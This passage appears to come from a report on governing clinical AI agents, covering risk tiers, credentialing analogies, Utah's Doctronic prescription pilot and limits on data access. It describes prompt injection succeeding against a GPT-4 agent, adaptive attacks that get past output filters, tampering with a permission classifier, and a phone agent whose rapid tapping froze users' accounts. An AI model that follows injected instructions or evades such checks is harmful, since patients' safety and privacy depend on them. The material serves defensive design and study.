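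That second version is closer to the law. The Act bans practices such as social scoring, but it doesn't ban urgent medical care, and it lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The medium tier is also a poor match, because "limited risk" usually refers to disclosure duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Those duties have little to do with a wrongly coded claim.

The legal class also depends largely on the system's intended purpose, while the catalogue's tier can change with the department or the time of day. Xu and colleagues describe a similar test in the EU's medical device rules, under which software that informs diagnosis or treatment may count as a medical device. So the mapping isn't sound as it stands, and a hospital has to determine a system's legal class separately from its internal tiers.

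Dhar and colleagues ran their software on synthetic patient records and in what they call a controlled pilot. They reported prediction accuracy, response times and time saved, including about 14 minutes per discharge summary. None of these figures measures whether the tiers prevented harm.

### Taking the highest of three ratings

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security outside health care, rate each action from three sides. Confidentiality covers how sensitive the data is, irreversibility how hard it would be to restore the earlier state, and reach how far the effects could spread. The risk of the action is the highest of the three:

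risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, reach)

Invented ratings between 0 and 1 show why this differs from an average.

| Action | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Reach | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a psychiatric note | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Move a clinic appointment | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

The average gives the two actions the same score because the note's low scores on irreversibility and reach offset its high score on confidentiality. Someone could lower the note's average further by adding a fourth criterion on which it scores zero, but its maximum would stay at 0.9.

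Using the maximum score also has drawbacks. An action that scores 0.9 on every criterion gets the same risk rating as one that scores 0.9 on one criterion and lower on the rest. Each new criterion can raise a rating but never lower it, so a long list of criteria tends to push every action into the top tier. The criteria also need comparable scales. Shi and colleagues suggest measuring confidentiality by the amount of information that could leak and irreversibility by the cost of recovery, but there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

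Likelihood enters through a separate trust value, not the risk rating. Trust depends on the source of the agent's information and the reliability of its tools. Shi and colleagues divide trust by risk and let the action run only if the result clears a threshold, which is 1.2 in one of their examples. If trust can't exceed 1, an action with a risk of 0.9 can't score above 1.11, so even a perfectly trusted agent couldn't take it alone. Some actions would then always require a person, which seems right for medicine. However, they assigned the numbers in their examples themselves and didn't measure whether the rule stops real attacks.

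Applied to two of the discharge agent's possible actions, the five schemes would probably come out like this:

| Scheme | What it ranks by | Preparing the diuretic order | Reading a psychiatric note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | How far the agent may act | Second level, under review | No separate rating |
| Xu and colleagues | Kind of work, with autonomy on its own scale | R2, with sign-off | No separate rating |
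| Thongprayoon and colleagues | Clinical consequence | A clinician confirms | Automatic, as part of organizing data |
| Dhar and colleagues | Task type, department and lateness | Low on an ordinary ward, by default | Low on an ordinary ward, by default |
| Shi and colleagues | Highest of three ratings | Depends on how hard an error is to undo | High, because of confidentiality |

### Reversibility and the psychiatric note

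There is a good case for ranking actions by reversibility instead of data sensitivity. Nearly everything in a patient's record is sensitive, so a sensitivity scale puts most of the agent's work in the upper tiers and does little to help a hospital decide what physicians should focus on. Reversibility also helps a hospital decide when review has to happen. Staff can check the agent's work afterwards if they can undo a mistake before it does harm; otherwise, they have to check it first. Xu and colleagues found that the systems in their survey consistently kept human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions.

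The psychiatric note is a hard case for this view. Suppose the woman with heart failure saw a psychiatrist ten years ago, and the agent opens the note while looking for old prescriptions. Opening the note doesn't change the record. Shi and colleagues rate read-only operations as low on irreversibility, so a scheme that used only that rating would let the agent open the note without asking anyone. But if the agent mentions the note in the discharge summary, her family doctor may learn something she wanted to keep private, and the hospital can't undo the disclosure.

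Unlike a nurse, an agent can start its next task with no memory of a note it has read, because software can delete the task history. This works only if the text hasn't already reached a draft, a log, the agent's long-term memory or a vendor's server. To be sure the note is gone, the hospital would have to track down every copy.

The reversibility criterion could still work if the hospital counted what people have learned as part of the state it would have to restore. Disclosing the note would then rate as irreversible, but so would every other disclosure, including that of her potassium level, and the hospital would again need sensitivity to tell them apart. It makes more sense to use reversibility for most questions about changing the record and sensitivity for questions about reading it. Taking the highest rating does this without a separate rule for each.

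A task also becomes harder to reverse as it progresses. The physician can delete a draft order, and the pharmacy can cancel a signed one until it hands over the tablets, but nobody can undo a dose the patient has swallowed. This is a reason to rate preparing an order and signing it as separate actions.

### A permission table for the discharge agent

The table below applies the highest-rating rule to the whole discharge. The ratings and time limits are invented, and a real hospital would need to set its own. Low-tier actions run and are logged. Medium-tier actions must first pass a check by fixed rules, and high-tier actions need a physician's approval each time. The agent has no tools for reserved actions.

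| Action | Rating that sets the tier | Tier | Review | Permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book one cardiology follow-up | All three low | Low | None beforehand; a clerk sees the booking | After one booking |
| Read recent laboratory results and the medication list | Confidentiality, medium | Medium | Software checks the patient and the dates | At discharge, or after 24 hours |
| Draft the discharge summary | Confidentiality, medium | Medium | Software marks it as a draft and blocks filing | When the physician signs or rejects it |
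| Prepare the diuretic order at the dose the physician chose | Irreversibility, medium | Medium | Software checks the drug, the dose and the latest potassium result | After 12 hours, or when a new result arrives |
| Propose a different drug or dose | Irreversibility, high | High | Physician approves before an order appears | After one proposal |
| Open a psychiatric note | Confidentiality, high | High | Physician approves that note | After one reading |
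| Send the signed summary to the family doctor | Irreversibility, high | High | Physician confirms the recipient | After one message |
| Sign an order or discharge the patient | Irreversibility, high | Reserved | Physician does it herself | Never granted |

In the rows about orders, the ratings are based on the harm that would follow if the physician signed without noticing a mistake, since an unsigned order isn't carried out. Signing has the same rating as proposing a new drug, but the rating doesn't determine who is accountable. The hospital reserves signing for clinicians because a named clinician has to answer for the decision.

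Several permissions end when a specified event occurs, either in addition to a deadline or instead of one. For example, if a 6 a.m. blood test shows that the patient's kidney function has declined, the order the agent prepared the night before should lapse even if its 12 hours aren't up, because it is based on outdated information. Unlike the calendar invitation in the Ontario case, no permission the hospital grants here lasts more than a day after the patient's discharge.

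For an uncomplicated discharge, the agent would need the physician to sign the summary, sign the order and confirm the recipient. Asking her about every laboratory result as well would risk approval fatigue. She might miss mistakes even with only three requests, but that is a separate issue.

The table shows what the agent may do after it has earned some trust. On the agent's first day, the hospital might switch on only the row for reading results and the medication list, and have the agent report what seems to be missing. The ratings in the table would stay the same. As evidence came in, the hospital could switch on other rows one at a time, and switch them off if the agent misbehaved.

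### Where tiers fail

Rating actions one by one misses harm that builds up over many of them. Shi and colleagues discuss a December 2025 incident involving the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent can operate other apps. Users had given the agent permission to tap the screen and asked it to grab tickets and flash-sale bargains. A single tap would have been harmless, but in the survey's reconstruction the agent tapped every 50 milliseconds, which looked like a bot to services such as WeChat and Alipay. They reportedly froze many users' accounts.

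Hospitals could have the same problem with scheduling. Moving one appointment is a low-tier action, but moving 300 in an hour could empty a clinic. An action's tier doesn't limit how many times an agent may perform it, so the permission has to set that limit, as the one-booking limit in the table does.

An agent can also infer a sensitive fact by combining records that look harmless on their own. Suppose the patient takes lithium, a common treatment for bipolar disorder. The agent would see it on the medication list and might see lithium levels among her laboratory results. It could then infer a psychiatric diagnosis without opening the note that the hospital placed in the high tier. Hiding the prescription would be dangerous, because some diuretics raise the amount of lithium in the blood. The hospital can't keep the diagnosis from the agent and still have it prepare the order safely, but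 it can check that the summary doesn't disclose more than the recipient needs.

Shi and colleagues argue that no method can catch every harmful sequence of actions. A check on the next step can miss a harmless action that prepares a harmful one, and no general method can predict everything an arbitrary agent will do. Their proof relies on the classic computer science result that no program can always determine whether another program will ever stop. This limit is less serious for hospitals because the proof covers arbitrary agents that may run forever, while a discharge agent has a short list of tools and the hospital can cap its number of calls. Software can also refuse a forbidden call without predicting what comes after it, but harmful sequences in which every call is allowed remain hard to catch.

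A label can be too broad even when the agent takes only one action. Thongprayoon and colleagues let agents prepare "draft documentation" automatically, which covers both a reminder about a missing test and a discharge summary with a full medication list. An error in the summary could lead the family doctor to continue the wrong drug. Xu and colleagues rate clinical documentation at R1 to R2 and list invented content and missing findings among its known failures. The two schemes are compatible if a clinician signs every document before anyone relies on it, but she can't tell from the shared label that the summary needs a closer reading than the reminder.

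A hospital can split a label like this into smaller ones, and it probably should for drugs and documents. But someone then has to keep the list current by rating every new drug, clinic and type of document. Anything they miss gets the default, which is the lowest tier in Dhar and colleagues' catalogue.

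## Clinician credentialing as a model for widening an agent's privileges

Hospitals already have a routine for trusting clinicians whose work they haven't seen. A cardiologist who joins the staff brings a degree, a licence and references, but the hospital decides which procedures she may do there, and colleagues watch her first cases. Checking her qualifications is called credentialing, and permitting her to do specific procedures is called privileging. Several people have proposed something similar for clinical AI, and Utah has been trying it on real prescriptions since the winter of 2025–26. The sequence of steps suits agents quite well, but it helps much less in deciding how many good cases an agent needs before its privileges are widened.

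### How a US hospital admits a clinician

The cardiologist's path goes roughly like this:

1. A state board licenses her. The licence is broad, and doesn't distinguish a heart specialist from a psychiatrist.
2. The hospital confirms her training and work history with the places that trained and employed her. Federal law also requires it to search the National Practitioner Data Bank, a file of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions, when she applies and every two years afterwards.
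3. She asks for privileges for named procedures. Under Medicare's rules for hospitals, the medical staff makes a recommendation and the governing body decides.
4. Colleagues evaluate her early work in each privilege.
5. The hospital keeps reviewing her work, and periodically decides whether to reappoint her.
6. If her work causes concern, the hospital can order a closer review, or restrict or suspend a privilege.

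The medical staff evaluates a practitioner's early work separately for each privilege. According to *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, guidance from the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, it does so when it has no documented evidence that the practitioner performs the privilege competently. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation Requirements*, a law firm's summary, notes that board certification, experience and reputation do not exempt a practitioner, and that the rule also covers existing staff who request a new privilege.

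Ongoing professional practice evaluation follows. StatPearls, a medical reference work, says it takes place more than once a year, with reappointment every two to three years. Hospitals choose the method, which might be direct observation, chart review or both, and Relias Media's *OPPE standards catch some facilities out* reports that the Joint Commission leaves the specifics to them. These rules therefore don't give hospitals a number of good cases an agent needs before gaining wider privileges.

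### Supervision levels for a single task

Medical training has a finer scale than privileges, which a clinician either holds or doesn't. Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, introduced entrustable professional activities in 2005. Each is a unit of work, such as discharging a patient with heart failure, that supervisors can hand to a trainee once she has shown she can do it unsupervised. In *Nuts and Bolts of Entrustable Professional Activities* (2013), ten Cate describes five levels of supervision, which have fairly close counterparts for the discharge agent.

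| Level | Trainee | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches, but doesn't do the task | Works silently on live cases, and nobody acts on its output |
| 2 | Does the task under direct supervision | A physician approves each action first |
| 3 | Works alone, with a supervisor quickly available | Acts, and passes unclear cases to a physician |
| 4 | Works with supervision at a distance or afterwards | Physicians check finished work, perhaps only a sample |
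| 5 | Supervises more junior trainees | Checks the work of other agents |

A trainee can be at level 4 for discharge summaries and at level 2 for changing a diuretic. Ten Cate also distinguishes a supervisor's decision to let a trainee handle tonight's discharge from a formal decision that she may handle discharges from now on. The formal decision should draw on several observers and occasions. For an agent, the first decision corresponds to approving one order, and the formal one to granting a standing permission.

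Ten Cate and Chen's *The Ingredients of a Rich Entrustment Decision* (2020) includes humility among the qualities supervisors look for besides competence. Humility here covers recognizing one's limits and asking for help. An agent's closest equivalent is escalating a case to a human, and a hospital can measure how often the agent escalates the right cases.

### From test cases to sampled review

Before using the discharge agent on the ward, the hospital would want evidence of how well it performs the specific task it will do there. A high score on medical exam questions wouldn't qualify it to prepare diuretic orders, just as a surgeon's record with knee operations wouldn't qualify her to operate on hearts.

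The next stage is a silent trial, in which the agent prepares an order for each real patient, the physician writes her own without seeing it, and the hospital compares the two. The agent can't cause a wrong dose during the trial, but it still needs access to real charts, so the privacy risk is nearly the same as in live use. The trial also can't show how carefully physicians will check the agent's drafts once they're used to the drafts being right.

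During full review, a physician approves every order before it takes effect. If the results are good enough, the hospital can check orders afterwards, and later check only a sample. The move to checking afterwards is the biggest change, because a mistake that would only have taken up the physician's time can now reach the patient. For the discharge agent, the hospital might relax review of appointment bookings this way but never relax review of orders.

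### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

The closest real example of these stages is outside hospitals. Doctronic, a New York start-up, offers Utah residents an AI system that renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

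A renewal takes five steps:

1. An outside service confirms the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the old label or pill bottle, and the system reads the drug and dose and matches the name.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a national network for prescription data. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
4. The system asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests.
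5. It applies clinical guidelines, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

The agent can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The approved list had 192 medicines, including vitamin E, the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic furosemide. The schedule for relaxing review treats every drug on the list alike, even though a needless renewal of vitamin E will rarely hurt anyone and a mistake with apixaban could cause a serious bleed.

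| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

News reports give other figures, which the signed agreement does not support. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Across the nine classes on the list, that would be 2,250 prescriptions, a much stricter test. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in Phase Two, which would be much less strict.

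It names the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for any of them. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, April 2026) added that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves on. Promotion therefore depends on more than a count of patients, but officials still decide what qualifies as "consistent safety".

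### Five months of results

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one physician supported 97% of the renewal recommendations. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

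Applied to an imaginary 1,000 requests, the percentages look like this:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first physician agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second physician agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither physician agrees | 22 |
| AI escalates, physician agrees | 193 |
| AI escalates, physician finds this overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 are the concerning ones, although "neither agrees" may only mean that both wanted a blood test first. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic's analyses rated the disagreements from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

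The 97% figure slightly overstates agreement with the AI. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, claims that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. A fair test of that claim would also have second physicians review a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. Both physicians also relied on the information that the AI had collected, so if it failed to ask about dizziness, neither would know that the patient had been dizzy.

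The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare cites the small sample as another limitation. The state has since begun an independent review.

The figures also come entirely from Phase One. Seven months into the pilot, a physician was still approving every renewal, although Becker's reported in January that the AI was renewing prescriptions without physician involvement. So far, the pilot's evidence from patient care therefore covers only how an AI performs with a physician checking it.

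### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter on April 20 urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that each refill calls for a fresh assessment of dose, side effects and interactions, and that a patient who keeps refilling without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

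The state refused the next day. It replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that it could modify or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed safety benchmarks. It also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. Physician review is a good answer for Phase One, but it doesn't address the board's main worry, which is what happens when physicians no longer review every renewal. The American College of Physicians objected more precisely, opposing any independent AI approval without a physician's review at the time.

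Whether that is too strict depends partly on how physicians renew prescriptions now. According to Doctronic's proposal, they often do so without any contact with the patient. If that's right, an AI that asks eight sets of questions might be more thorough than usual practice. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, sees a different difficulty. He says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash, someone has to judge whether the drug caused it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The five-month results don't support this, because they compare the AI's decisions with physicians' opinions, not its patients' health with that of other patients.

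Another criticism is that the agent has too little access. It doesn't work from the patient's own chart, and her regular doctor gets no alert when it renews a drug. Matt Pavelle, the other co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic sends its refill data to Surescripts, where connected record systems can find it. The doctor can then see the refill if she looks, but this doesn't help the agent find a kidney test that the patient has forgotten, which matters for a drug like furosemide. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's EHR, and the state's slides for the board list improved EHR requirements among the changes to the pilot. An agent may therefore need access to more of the patient's record before it can safely act with less supervision.

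The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

### What 250 clean cases show

Even if physicians had found no errors in the first 250 cases, the true error rate could still be well above zero. A short calculation gives an upper limit for it.

If the agent errs in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. If the error rate were any higher, there would be less than a one in 20 chance of seeing no errors.

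(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 250 clean cases, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. The record is compatible with as many as 120 errors in the next 10,000 renewals.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (Phase One) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 (Phases One and Two) | 0.24% | 24 |
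| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. But one error in 250 cases raises the bound to about 1.9%, and three errors raise it to 3.1%. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, 250 clean cases count as 200, and the bound becomes 1.5%. Pavelle says many patients return for a second and third prescription, and counting each of their renewals as an independent case would make the bound too low.

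The bound is also specific to the mix of drugs the patients took. If 15 of the 250 took a blood thinner and all 15 renewals were fine, the bound for blood thinners alone is about 18%. This is a reason to count cases separately for the riskier drugs, as Becker's account of the rules suggests.

In 3% of the AI's recommended renewals, neither physician agreed, so the actual record isn't error-free unless the state treats those disagreements as harmless. That may be reasonable, but someone needs to define in writing what counts as an error before the results come in.

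Sampled review is weaker still. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets 1.2% of them, or 12, wrong. The chance that a 5% sample includes none of the 12 is 0.95¹², or about 54%. A 10% sample would still miss all of them 28% of the time. Pharmacists and patients can raise concerns between reviews, and the agreement also has software review every interaction. That software is in effect at ten Cate's fifth level, supervising another AI, and would need its own tested record before anyone relied on it.

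### Why a clinician needs fewer cases

Hospitals can trust a surgeon after a few observed operations because they already know a good deal about surgeons in general. If colleagues watch a surgeon's first ten operations and see no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 26%. But those ten cases confirm an expectation that already has strong support. A surgeon who handles ten ordinary cases well, after years of training, will probably recognize when the eleventh is different.

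Good work on one task is weaker evidence of how well an agent will do the next than it is for a physician. In *PhysicianBench*, an agent wrote an urgent referral into its plan but never created it, a mistake that a competent physician would be unlikely to make in that form. When an agent's skills are this uneven, the decision to widen its privileges has to depend more on the number of cases it has handled.

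Copies of an agent make this worse because they all share the same faults, whereas a physician's colleagues often catch what she misses. Suppose a fault affects one patient in 500, perhaps those who take a particular pair of drugs. There is about a 61% chance that it never appears among the first 250 patients. After promotion, every copy has the fault, and it would affect about 20 of 10,000 patients.

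An agent also bears no personal liability, so any pressure to be careful falls on the companies and clinicians behind it.

### Manipulated input

An agent's record with ordinary patients is very weak evidence of how it will handle patients who lie. The 3/n bound depends on future cases resembling past ones, and someone trying to trick the agent will choose a case that doesn't. If a trick works once, it may work every time until someone fixes the weakness it exploits.

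An outside team attacked the Doctronic system and found potential vulnerabilities. The state responded that the guardrails substantially limit harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The hard stops answer the concern, since they hold even if a patient persuades the model, but the point about typical users does not, because the concern was users who manipulate the system.

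Standard benchmarks have the same gap. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of what agents can accomplish don't by themselves measure resistance to attack. It cites an experiment in which injected instructions succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 about one time in four. Newer models may resist better, but a hospital would have to test that, however many uneventful discharges its agent had completed. During the discharge agent's trial, the hospital could plant false instructions in outside letters and see whether the agent follows them.

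### Renewal after a model update

Reviewing a physician every two or three years is usually enough because physicians change slowly, but a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight. The new version may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly.

Doctronic's plans show how easily this can happen. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its escalations overly cautious. That may well be sensible, but the tuned system will approve cases that the tested one escalated, and the physicians' record on approvals won't cover those cases. The agreement provides for regular updates to guidelines and safety settings, but doesn't restart the count of 250 patients after an update. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health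 Forum* that vendors may make significant changes after adoption with less scrutiny than at the start. The company also hopes to add GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, though it left injectables off the first list for safety. A hospital would conduct a new focused evaluation when it gave even an experienced surgeon a new privilege.

Starting again from zero after every update would be very slow, and could leave a known flaw in place while the fix waits for approval. A hospital could do something in between:

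1. Require the vendor to announce updates, and keep the old version running until the new one passes.
2. Run the new version on stored cases that physicians have already reviewed.
3. Have physicians look only at the cases where the two versions differ.
4. Return the agent to full review for a limited number of live cases, with more of them if the versions differed often.

If the new version matches the old on 1,210 of 1,250 stored cases, physicians read only the other 40. This works for the discharge agent, whose input is mostly a chart, but less well for an agent that interviews patients, because the new version may ask a question that the stored conversation doesn't answer.

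### Testing at a scale no clinician could match

A hospital can use stored cases to test an agent more extensively than it could test a clinician applying for privileges. It can have the agent work through 30,000 discharges, which it could not ask of a cardiologist before her first day. It can give the agent the same patient twice, once with normal potassium and once with a dangerous level, and check that the order changes. It can also repeat one case many times to see whether the agent is consistent, which the models in *PhysicianBench* often weren't, and test the agent on rare emergencies that a supervised trainee might not see for years.

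Judging the results takes more work than running the cases. If a physician needs five minutes per result, 30,000 of them take 2,500 hours. Test writers can avoid this review by building the right answer into the case, for example with a drug interaction that should always stop a renewal. But then the test covers only the dangers they thought of. Invented patients also tend to know their doses and answer the question asked, so a 0.01% error rate on them may not hold for real patients on the ward.

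Large-scale tests are therefore best for keeping out bad agents and checking updates quickly. Live cases still need full review, though the tests could justify shortening it. Doctronic's evidence before the pilot was a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Under the Joint Commission's approach, that study wouldn't count as evidence for the privilege of renewing a blood thinner for someone who has taken it for years, because that is a different task.

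### Proposals to license clinical AI

Privileges cover what an agent may do in one hospital, while a licence would determine whether it may practise at all. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued in *Health Affairs* for a licensing framework for AI. Utah's slides include a version of this idea among four long-term models. The AI would go through training that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates, then a "digital residency" that the state monitors, after which the state's licensing division would police it as it does physicians. The other three models are AI under a physician's oversight, evidence from structured trials, and monitoring throughout the system's life. Syed and colleagues propose something like the last model, with a decision gate at each phase from specification to monitoring, but they haven't tested it.

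The licensing model depends on an FDA willing to take on the role. In January the agency told Politico that the Utah program was outside its purview. By July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived the requirements and the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

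Physicians' organizations object to the premise. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, says that an AI practising on its own should meet the same standards as humans, and he doesn't think it can. His group has an interest in who may prescribe, but the evidence so far doesn't prove him wrong. Unlike local privileges, a licence would alert other hospitals when one finds a problem. When a hospital suspends a physician's privileges for more than 30 days over her competence or conduct, it has to report her to the National Practitioner Data Bank. A fault in a widely sold agent puts patients at risk in every hospital that uses it, so those hospitals need to know even sooner.

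Utah has meanwhile changed how it approves pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a Nolla Health program in which AI writes new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, those for the next 400 patients weekly, and at least 10% each month after that. If the first 100 cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is easier to accept when the likely harm is dry or peeling skin. Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. August AI, which plans to refill medicines for long-term conditions as Doctronic does, will need written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight.

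## Limiting access to the data each task needs

However well an agent has performed, its next task usually needs only a small part of the record. After 1,250 clean cases, the discharge agent has no more need for the patient's insurance number than it had on its first day. A hospital can limit an agent's access to what the task needs in two ways. Task scoping sets the permissions when someone assigns the task. A pre-execution gate checks each request as the agent makes it. Researchers have tested both, though not on real patients, and both sometimes blocked access that the task required.

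### Task scoping

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) defines the permissions for a task t as a set of pairs:

Π = {(s, x) : s ∈ tools(t), x ∈ actions(t, s)}

Here tools(t) is the set of tools the task needs, and actions(t, s) is the set of actions, such as read or write, that the agent has to perform with tool s. The agent receives Π when the task starts and loses it when the task ends. For the discharge, Π would include (appointments, create) but not (appointments, delete).

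The hard part is getting from a physician's sentence to the right set. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, by the independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan, grants a permission only if role, task and policy all allow it. On a ward, that would work like this:

1. The physician assigns the task in writing: prepare this patient's discharge, with a cardiology visit next week and the diuretic at the dose she has chosen.
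2. A fixed list sets the most that any agent in her department may hold.
3. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, reads the assignment and gives each permission a confidence between 0 and 1. The software keeps those that clear a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions.
4. Policy rules break up forbidden combinations. If the agent would be able both to read charts and to email outsiders, for example, a rule might remove the email permission.
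5. The agent receives credentials for whatever is left and starts work.

The table shows the third step with Noyan's main thresholds. The risk ratings and confidences are invented.

| Permission | Risk | Threshold | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a clinic appointment | Low | 0.3 | 0.88 | Granted |
| Read laboratory results | Medium | 0.5 | 0.96 | Granted |
| Read psychiatric notes | High | 0.7 | 0.08 | Withheld |
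| Read notes from earlier admissions | High | 0.7 | 0.55 | Withheld |

The last row may well be a mistake, since an earlier admission could record a bad reaction to a diuretic.

Because the classifier reads the assignment before the agent opens the chart, instructions hidden in the chart can't influence it. Someone could still tamper with the assignment, for instance by getting a physician to paste an outside letter into it, and Noyan concedes that the classifier would then grant too much access. The classifier also has to decide before anyone knows what the agent will find. If the latest potassium result is dangerously high, the agent may need heart tracings that the assignment gave no reason to include.

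### Pre-execution gates

A gate makes its decisions during the task, so it can take account of what has come up. When the discharge agent calls the laboratory search for a potassium result, the gate handles the call in three steps:

1. The gate holds the call before it reaches the EHR and compares it with the task and the hospital's policy. It doesn't see the data that the call would return.
2. If the task needs the data, the gate lets the call through.
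3. If not, the gate refuses, and the agent has to carry on without the data or ask a person.

The gate can be a fixed rule or a second model. A rule is fast and predictable, but it only works if the software can identify the type of task the agent is doing. A model can infer the purpose from free text, but each check then requires an extra model call, and another system processes the request.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* describes a component that decides which records a task justifies. The data systems then search only those records. An agent summarizing a patient's cardiology history would retrieve only that part of the record, even if its connector could open the whole EHR. The component also tracks the session, so a hospital could stop an agent that has opened one patient's chart from opening another's before it finishes. Krti Tallam,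 who designed the architecture, found that the core decision software took less than ten microseconds per decision. The clinical agent is a worked example, and Tallam has not tested the full system with a live agent.

The agent can also expose data through the requests it sends to tools. To book a cardiology visit, the discharge agent might send the scheduling tool the patient's full diagnosis list when the tool needs only her record number and a date. In the tests reported in *ToolMinimize* (2026), the average call carried 5.88 items of personal data, about 3.7 of them unnecessary, and health-care calls had the highest overall exposure score. Software that rewrote the calls removed most of the excess, and every task still finished. A stricter privacy checker removed slightly more, but only 3% of tasks finished.

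### Why filtering afterwards is too late

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after the search as insufficient alone, because the database has already released the passages and nothing else keeps them from the model if the filter fails. This approach lets the agent search freely and removes the excess before it reaches the model, which is easier to build than restricting the search. The paper compares it with labelling each passage so that the search skips forbidden ones, and with keeping the most sensitive records in a separate store.

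Filtering the agent's answer happens even later, after the model has processed the data. By then the data may have influenced the model's reasoning, entered a log or gone out in another tool call. The filter can still enforce a rule about what a reader may learn, but not one about what the agent may see, because the agent has already seen the data. Tallam makes this argument about clinical documentation under the minimum necessary standard.

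Answer filters also miss many leaks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested a filter that blocked text matching eight consecutive words of the source. It stopped long verbatim copying completely, but an attacker who could ask three questions, each adapted to the last answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The test used a small model, Qwen3-8B, but a larger one can reword a fact at least as easily.

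### Task scoping on office work

In September 2026, Noyan evaluated task scoping on 600 written tasks for an invented company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan used 500 tasks for training and the other 100 to test three classifiers: RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained for the job; Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that saw six examples; and a simple word-frequency method as a baseline.

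| Classifier | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |
| Word frequency | 33% | 43% |

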